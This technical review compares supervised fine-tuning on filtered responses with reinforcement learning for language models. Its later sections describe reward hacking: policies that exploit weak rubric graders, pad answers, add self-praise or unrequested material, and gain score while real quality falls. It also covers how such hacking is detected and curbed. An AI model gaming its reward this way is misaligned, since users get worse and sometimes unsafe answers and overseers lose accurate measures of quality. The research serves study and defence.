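$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\, r=1\big]$$

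Failing responses have a reward of 0 and add nothing to the first average, so it equals the pass rate times an average over passing responses. SFT moves the parameters in the direction of this second average when it trains on passing responses that the current policy has just written. For a single prompt, the RL and SFT updates therefore differ only in size.

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so failing responses get a negative weight. The baseline makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average, so these negative weights don't add information that SFT lacks. Subtracting the same number from every reward has no effect on average because probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses zero.

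In the ice example, suppose the policy writes A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each, and the grader fails only D, for its false explanation. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, which raises or lowers that response's probability. SFT on A, B and C changes their numbers by +0.083 each and D's by −0.25, although D is not in the training set. The policy gradient changes the same numbers by +0.0625 each for A, B and C and −0.1875 for D, exactly three quarters as much, with or without a baseline.

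The factor $p$ matters more when a batch contains several prompts. Suppose the policy passes 80% of the time on an easy question and 10% on a hard one. Keeping every passing response gives the easy question eight times as many training examples as the hard one, the same weighting as the plain policy gradient. The two questions get equal weight if only one passing response is kept for each. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the ratio from 8 to 6.

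Limiting the number of correct responses used per prompt can have a large effect. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to check code, tested fine-tuning on correct responses, with new responses sampled after every update. Training on all the correct responses gave a score of 51.2, while training on at most five per prompt gave 67.2. *Aletheia* attributes the lower score to overfitting on easy examples, which supplied most of the correct responses.

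### What a fixed dataset loses

Filtered fine-tuning often uses responses that the starting model $\pi_0$ generated before training. As the policy moves away from $\pi_0$, the fine-tuning update stops matching the reinforcement learning update. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning then maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

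The derivation takes two steps. The expected reward of the new policy can be written as an average over the old samples, with each sample weighted by how much more likely the new policy is to write it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\, r\right]$$

Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1+\ln u$. Applying this to the probability ratio, with rewards that are never negative, gives

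$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

With pass/fail rewards, the first term is the SFT objective on the passing responses. The table shows how a passing response counts in the true objective and in the bound.

| New probability ÷ old probability | True objective | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
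| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.30 |

The bound and the reinforcement learning objective agree at the start of training and separate as the policy changes. The bound also severely penalises the policy for ceasing to produce any accepted response, whereas reinforcement learning does not penalise it for replacing one correct explanation with another.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the training examples. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), they multiply each response's loss by the probability ratio, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a more general version, in which a third distribution between the old and new policies can bring the bound closer to the true objective.

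A loose bound does not by itself make SFT worse. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, SFT on passing responses would produce a policy that writes only passing responses, so reinforcement learning could not improve the pass rate. In practice, teams have few samples, the fit is imperfect, and users ask questions that were not in the training set.

Fresh samples, bad responses and graded scores could then give reinforcement learning an advantage. Score-weighted SFT can also use graded scores, but bad responses are harder to use with a fixed dataset. An objective that lowers their log-probability has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering D's probability long after the policy has stopped producing it. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), removing negative examples avoids this failure and makes training stable.

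When the accepted responses come from another writer, SFT differs more sharply from reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) analyses SFT as if it were a policy gradient. Converting an average over given texts $y^*$ into an average over the policy's own samples requires dividing by the probability of each text:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

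SFT's implied reward is zero for every response except the exact training text, and the less likely the policy is to write that text, the larger the reward. A text that the policy would write once in 10,000 attempts gets a reward of 10,000. *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that this may severely limit how well SFT generalises, and proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. This reduces the influence of unlikely tokens, but the model may need to learn some of them.

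Reinforcement learning may also need less human judgment than fine-tuning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) find most support for the idea that reinforcement learning helps when good responses are easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that score well under that rule. For example, a few comparisons might teach a reward model that trapped air is the wrong explanation, while a policy trained directly on the same comparisons has to learn how to write a good answer. But a team could also use the reward model to filter new responses for SFT, so the argument supports using reward models and fresh samples more than it supports any particular way of updating the policy.

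### Fresh samples and failed responses

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and compared methods that use failed responses differently. In each round, the current policy generated four new responses to each of 1,024 problems. One method, RAFT, applied SFT to only the correct responses. RAFT++ added PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

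| Method | Uses failed responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to training only on successes, which quickly made the policy's responses more alike, so it found fewer new solutions. Loosening the upper clipping limit preserved more variety and improved RAFT++ later in training.

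Training on wrong responses could also do harm. The version of REINFORCE in the table gives a correct response +1 and a wrong one −1. If all four responses to a problem are wrong, the update makes each of them less likely but gives the policy no example of a correct one. Removing problems with only wrong responses improved REINFORCE more than any other change, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. GRPO ignores such problems because their rewards are all equal. Much of GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning therefore came from choosing better training data, which fine-tuning can also do.

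*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested the more common form of filtering, which takes less compute because responses are sampled only once from the starting model. The task was to apply a series of filters and operations to a range of integers and report the result. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SFT and with GRPO, using the same prompts and answer checker for both. On the easy and mixed sets of 100 prompts, each method also had 19,200 sampled responses. GRPO had more samples than SFT on the curated set, which contained the 73 mixed prompts that the starting model answered correctly one to seven times out of eight. The starting model scored 67.3% on the test.

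| Training prompts | SFT on correct responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The gap is unlikely to come from poor tuning of SFT, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each set of prompts and only one recipe for GRPO. Nearly all the benefit was on harder problems. On the hardest third of the test, the starting model scored 29.0%, the SFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

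Repeating the sampling helped SFT a little. Three rounds on the curated prompts, each with new responses from the latest model, raised its score to 70.1% and closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO also learned from failures, refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and had more samples, any of which could have contributed to the remaining gap.

These results are compatible with the near-tie Xiong and colleagues found. Xiong's version of SFT took new samples in every round and drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's version trained repeatedly on correct responses to at most 100 prompts. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses to the mixed prompts came from hard prompts. A limit on correct responses per prompt, like the one that worked in *Aletheia*, might have narrowed the gap. Chaudhry raises this possibility but did not test it.

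GRPO did not make new problems solvable in this experiment. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. Reinforcement learning made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Like filtering, it works only if the model sometimes produces a good response.

### Forgetting and generalisation

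Training on one task can make a model worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much this happens with SFT and GRPO on mathematics, chemistry questions, tool use and a robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. For similar improvement on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with GRPO but fell considerably with SFT, especially in mathematics.

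They found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment, whichever method they used, and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment also shows why the two methods move the model different distances from its starting point. The model saw a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already tends to give, while SFT trains it towards the dataset's labels, which may be correct answers it rarely gives.

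Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would require the smallest change to the model. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the responses a model trains on rather than from the update rule.

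One of the tested methods gave correct responses a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, which by the derivation above is SFT on fresh, accepted responses. It also stayed close to the starting model, so learning from failures was not the cause either. A team that trains on filtered, recent responses from its own policy can therefore expect little forgetting, but risks more if it trains on a stronger model's answers.

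The evidence on generalisation is less settled. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning transferred better than SFT to new kinds of problems. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points on problems with larger ranges and more steps than any in training. But between 20% and 55% of GRPO's responses on these problems reached the length limit and scored zero, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion. Chaudhry also cites a study of models that process images and text, in which SFT on examples of suitable difficulty generalised better than GRPO.

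### The same rubrics as filter and reward

The experiments so far mostly used answers that a program could check. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison closer to rated responses by using the same kind of rubric for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Language models wrote rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

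For SFT, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each selected prompt. The team kept the answer with the highest rubric score if it was above 0.6, which gave 30,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote eight responses per prompt, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored them against the rubric. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
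|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medicine | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| CreateWriting-V3, creative writing | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Arena Hard V2, chat | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 |

Some of the gains printed beside the absolute scores are wrong, so the scores are safer to use. For example, the smaller 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.1 to 60.3 on HealthBench with reinforcement learning, but the printed gain is 46.4.

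Li and colleagues describe a consistent order in which reinforcement learning does better than SFT and the combination does better than either alone, but there are exceptions. On creative writing, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.9 with SFT and 62.9 with reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond, SFT lowered the smaller model's score from 36.2 to 34.7.

The experimental setup gave reinforcement learning several advantages. It used all 110,000 prompts, while SFT used 30,000 examples. With eight responses per prompt and up to five passes through the data, the grader could have scored as many as 4.4 million responses, compared with six candidates for each SFT example. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of the five subjects, but trained only one general SFT model. The SFT answers also came from GPT-5.1, so the experiment compares learning from another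 model's responses with learning from the model's own, as well as SFT with reinforcement learning.

Selecting better answers for SFT seems unlikely to close a 22-point gap on HealthBench. In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the number of candidate answers per question from 1 to 12. The average rubric score of the selected answers rose from 63.5 to 79.5, but the HealthBench score of the model trained on them rose only from 43.6 to 48.8. Most of the benefit of SFT came from imitating GPT-5.1, even without selection among its answers. This test did not include answers from the policy itself or new samples during training, the changes that helped SFT in mathematics.

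HealthBench is scored with rubrics, so training a policy to satisfy rubric criteria prepares it for this kind of test. The results on GPQA-Diamond and IFEval are better evidence of a general benefit, because those scores depend mostly on fixed answers or mechanical checks. Reinforcement learning scored 12.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points higher on IFEval.

As the last column of the table shows, starting with SFT raised the final IFBench score by 14.3 points but made almost no difference on GPQA-Diamond. This suggests that SFT and reinforcement learning have different effects. SFT can teach the model a useful way of answering that it would rarely have produced before training, and reinforcement learning can then make it more reliable.

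### Policies trained on human ratings and comparisons

NVIDIA's experiments with human feedback show how much the result depends on the form of reinforcement learning. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. For PPO and REINFORCE, they used the reward model that performed best in their tests.

| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Average response, characters |
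|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| DPO, scaled by strength of preference | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

The other two versions of DPO also scored about 53 on Arena Hard, slightly below the starting model. PPO's lead over the starting model was within the margin of error. REINFORCE gained 29 points, although it used the same reward model and prompts as PPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's value model introduced errors that REINFORCE's leave-one-out baseline avoided.

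Longer answers may explain part of this result. The policy trained with REINFORCE wrote responses 27% longer than the starting model's, and the Arena Hard scores are not corrected for length. But the policy also gained 19.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, which does correct for length. All three benchmarks used versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so they could share other biases.

The training conditions also differed. REINFORCE sampled four responses per prompt and took 64 node-hours of computing, compared with 50 for PPO and 16 for DPO. Wang and colleagues tried more settings for PPO than for the other methods because PPO was more sensitive to them. Most importantly, the study didn't test SFT on the responses that the reward model scored highest. Its results support training on fresh responses over DPO on stored ones, but they don't show whether SFT on the best fresh responses would have worked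 as well.

The large gain came without obvious forgetting. REINFORCE changed scores from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), from 91.6 to 90.9 on school mathematics, and from 80.5 to 83.5 on programming.

HelpSteer2, an earlier paper by the same team, compared SteerLM 2.0, PPO and iterative DPO on Llama 3 70B and found no overall winner. The training used the HelpSteer2 ratings or a regression reward model fitted to them. SteerLM 2.0 trains the policy to match requested ratings. In iterative DPO, the policy wrote ten responses to each prompt and trained on the best and worst.

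| Policy | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without ratings | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Each method that used ratings came first on at least one test. The margins of error on Arena Hard overlap, and SteerLM 2.0 led only on MT-Bench, the test used for model selection. PPO lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by four points, so reinforcement learning does not always preserve existing abilities. The methods also trained on different data, with PPO using the HelpSteer2 prompts, SteerLM 2.0 using 20,000 prompts from another collection, and iterative DPO using both.

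The quality of the reward model may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the later one, Wang and colleagues also ran PPO with the older HelpSteer2 reward model. The resulting model scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, below the starting model's 55.7, while PPO with the newer reward model reached 58.6. Reinforcement learning with a mediocre reward model may therefore fail to improve a model, or even make it worse.

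### OpenAI's two models of 2022

In 2022, OpenAI offered text-davinci-002, which used the filtered fine-tuning method FeedME, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Scale AI compared the two when text-davinci-003 came out. After seeing four examples, the fine-tuned model correctly classified 91.6% of 250 restaurant and business reviews, and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model was more than 30% more accurate than the fine-tuned model. It was also much better at writing rhyming verse.

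The RLHF model's outputs were about 65% longer than the older model's. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it averaged 42 words, compared with the older model's 23. Scale AI called the extra text in the RLHF model's summaries typically beneficial but also wordy.

This comparison of two products was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI could have changed the prompts, the amount of feedback or the underlying model between releases, and any of these changes could have produced the differences. Scale AI also had an interest in a favourable result because it had supplied the human feedback for the newer model. The comparison is consistent with a benefit from RLHF, but it cannot show how much of the difference RLHF caused, if any.

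### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

A fair test would give every method the same starting model, prompts, rubrics and grader. The policy would write all the training responses itself, so that no method could gain by copying a stronger model. Each method would have the same number of scored responses and the same budget for trying settings. The experiment could then add one ingredient at a time:

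1. SFT on the best response to each prompt, with all samples taken from the starting model.
2. The same SFT, with new samples from the current policy at every step.
3. SFT on every fresh response, weighted by its rubric score.
4. Reinforcement learning on the same fresh responses, with a baseline that gives poor ones a negative weight.

The second version would measure the value of fresh samples, the third the value of graded scores, and the fourth the value of making bad responses less likely. All four would need the same total weight for each prompt, because *Aletheia* shows that changing this balance alone can alter the result by 16 points. Researchers could repeat the series starting from a model already trained on a stronger model's answers, since the combination did best in RubricHub.

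The final assessment would need a grader that played no part in training, along with human judgments and tests with fixed answers. Researchers would compare the policies at similar response lengths and distances from the starting model, and report the full cost of each method. Generating and scoring fresh samples accounts for much of the expense of reinforcement learning, so a version of SFT that does this at every step may match its results without saving much money.

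## What happens when a score is optimised too hard?

Reinforcement learning raised scores more than fine-tuning did in most of the experiments above, which also gives it more chance to exploit errors in the score. Reward models, ratings and rubrics all contain errors, and a method that selects high-scoring responses will select some because of those errors.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both following bell curves. If a response scores $s$ points above average, its true quality is above average by an expected

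$$s \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of the errors is a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of a response's score advantage reflects quality, so a response that scores 4 points above average is only about 3 points better than average. Stricter selection still improves quality in this case, but by less than it raises scores.

Response quality can start to fall when the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves towards unusual responses. For example, if the reward model has learned to favour length, the policy may write answers far longer than any the annotators compared. The padding makes these answers worse while the reward keeps rising.

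### The 2022 experiments on reward models

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised responses against the smaller models with either best-of-n selection or PPO.

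The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly errors offset them. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the distance at which quality starts to decline. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

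The KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments. It made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve but did not improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. Fitting new reward models during training, as Meta did for Llama 2, should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final true score by $\beta d \log k$.

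Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses mathematically how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons.

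### How far each method moves the policy

One round of filtering can change a model's responses only to a limited extent. In best-of-four selection, a response has to be among the four samples to be chosen, so selection can make it at most four times as common. If a model invents a source in one answer out of 10,000, at most four in 10,000 selected answers will contain an invented source, even if the grader always rates those answers highest.

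The KL divergence has a limit for a similar reason. Rank all possible responses from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random response is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ has the probability density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses:

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

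Researchers long used this formula as the exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves it is only an upper bound. The value is in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

| Selection | Largest possible divergence |
|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 nats |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 nats |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.91 nats |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.00 nats |

A rating threshold works similarly. If a quarter of the responses to a prompt pass, the divergence of the accepted responses is $-\log 0.25$, or 1.39 nats.

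Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the policy's divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Repeated filtering also has no fixed limit on how far the model can drift from the original. *BOND* (2024) explains that taking the best of $N$ responses from a model that already writes like the best of $N$ is equivalent to taking the best of $N^2$ from the original model, and that $M$ rounds are equivalent to the best of $N^M$. Five rounds of best-of-four selection amount to best-of-1,024, which limits drift to 5.93 nats, and ten rounds amount to roughly best-of-a-million, which raises the limit to 12.9. SuperHF filters again at every training step, so it needs its penalty for drifting from the starting model.

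These limits apply to the selected responses, but a model that trains on them for many passes can still drift away from them. If the responses come from a different model, they may already be far from what the model being trained would write. Distance is also a poor measure of harm. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection but reached a higher peak in true quality. A small, targeted change can also alter a model's behaviour a lot.

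### A weak grader and a panel of three

Rubrics make the standard explicit, but a grader still has to apply it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much a policy gains from the grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and another with a strong one, gpt-oss-120B.

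A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy, according to the training grader. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the panel unanimously rejected:

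$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. $N$ is 1 if the training grader credits a criterion now but did not at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the policy's answer about ice newly earns credit for being correct (weight 3) and short (weight 1), but all three panel members judge the answer incorrect. The exploitation rate for that answer is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

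| Field | With the weak grader | With the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the policy's apparent new successes were ones that no panel member accepted. The weak grader's score kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

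The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong training grader scored about 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel may have rejected some credits that were deserved. But the results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics and a different grader. Training with the weak grader raised the HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

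Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake, and found three kinds of similar size:

- The grader accepted part of a requirement (36.0%). For example, it might mark an answer about ice as complete when the answer gives the density but not the cause.
- The grader treated something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%). A criterion might require the statement that water expands on freezing, and the grader infers this from a remark that ice is less dense.
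- The grader matched the topic too loosely (29.4%). It might accept trapped air as equivalent to an open crystal structure.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total for both graders, and those shares hardly changed during training. A better grader therefore makes fewer mistakes but does not eliminate any one kind.

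### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. To test this, the same team compared the original model with the medical policy trained by the strong grader. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

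| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It's easy to list what a good answer should include, but there are too many ways to be misleading or long-winded to list them all. During training, responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims.

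The instructions for judging without a rubric may have increased the contrast, because they listed conciseness as a quality to rate and put special emphasis on false claims. The analysis is also correlational, and the team trained each policy only once. But the explanation fits the results on HealthBench, where the rubrics contain more penalties and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

The way the program adds up the points also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a test of the reward on medical answers before any training. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore make up for missing the main decision by adding unrequested material.

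After reinforcement learning on such a reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

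The research team then kept the same criteria but changed how the grader combined them. When it gave one overall rating based on the whole checklist, the policy scored 36.7 on the physicians' criteria. When it gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the response met all of them, the policy scored 34.9. Shortening the answers by 42% alone left the score at 27.1. These changes recovered up to 40% of the loss, but every version remained well below the untrained model. The results support using overall ratings, which also worked best in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The effect of training also varied between tasks. In creative and other writing, training on the ordinary weighted sum raised the equivalent score by 16 points.

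### Planting a bias to watch the policy find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a grader's biases a policy has exploited, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

The bonus $b$ is 1 if a response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed layout. The team trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on medical conversations and on instruction-following tasks, and recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately.

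The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessings in medical conversations, but not until step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. The policy found a feature sooner if good responses already tended to contain it early in training. Training then reinforced the feature along with the qualities that made those responses good. Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Use of the fixed layout rose more slowly, probably because the model could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked.

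Some biased rewards did severe damage. Training with an unbiased reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but when the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. Scores on Arena Hard sometimes hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that benchmark could miss the problem.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. The agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

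Across the six runs, the best version's estimates of the step where hacking began were off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. These errors don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms in healthy runs. Real graders have many overlapping biases, which may be harder to find than one planted bias with a large bonus.

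### Stopping early and hiding criteria

A stronger grader was the most effective remedy for grading mistakes in the Scale AI experiments, but it costs more at every training step. Stopping before quality declines is cheaper if the developer can tell when to stop. The training grader's score doesn't show when that is, because under the weak grader it kept rising until at or very near the end of training.

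Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The program then calculates how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]\text{ per token}$$

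The average is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. During training, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when $\Delta$ peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best, on a 100-point scale. Stopping when the training grader's score peaked gave a panel score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. Because $\Delta$ compares the policy with responses written to satisfy the rubric, it can't detect that the rubric undervalues brevity.

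*Rubric Dropout* instead makes the reward harder to exploit by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a list may earn a point for good organisation on thousands of prompts, but it can't rely on that point if the criterion is sometimes missing. The method scores all responses in a group with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable, and developers still evaluate the policy with the full rubric.

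Removing criteria at random leaves the policy's average incentives unchanged apart from their scale, but it makes some of them noisier. If $f$ is the share of criteria removed and $\delta_k$ is a response's lead over its group on criterion $k$, the variance that this adds to its total lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

A response that leads by 1 on a single criterion of weight 4 gets four times as much added variance as one that leads by 1 on four criteria of weight 1, although their total weighted leads are equal. In theory, the added variance slows learning more when a lead comes from a trick that satisfies one criterion than when it comes from broad improvement. The research team offers this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

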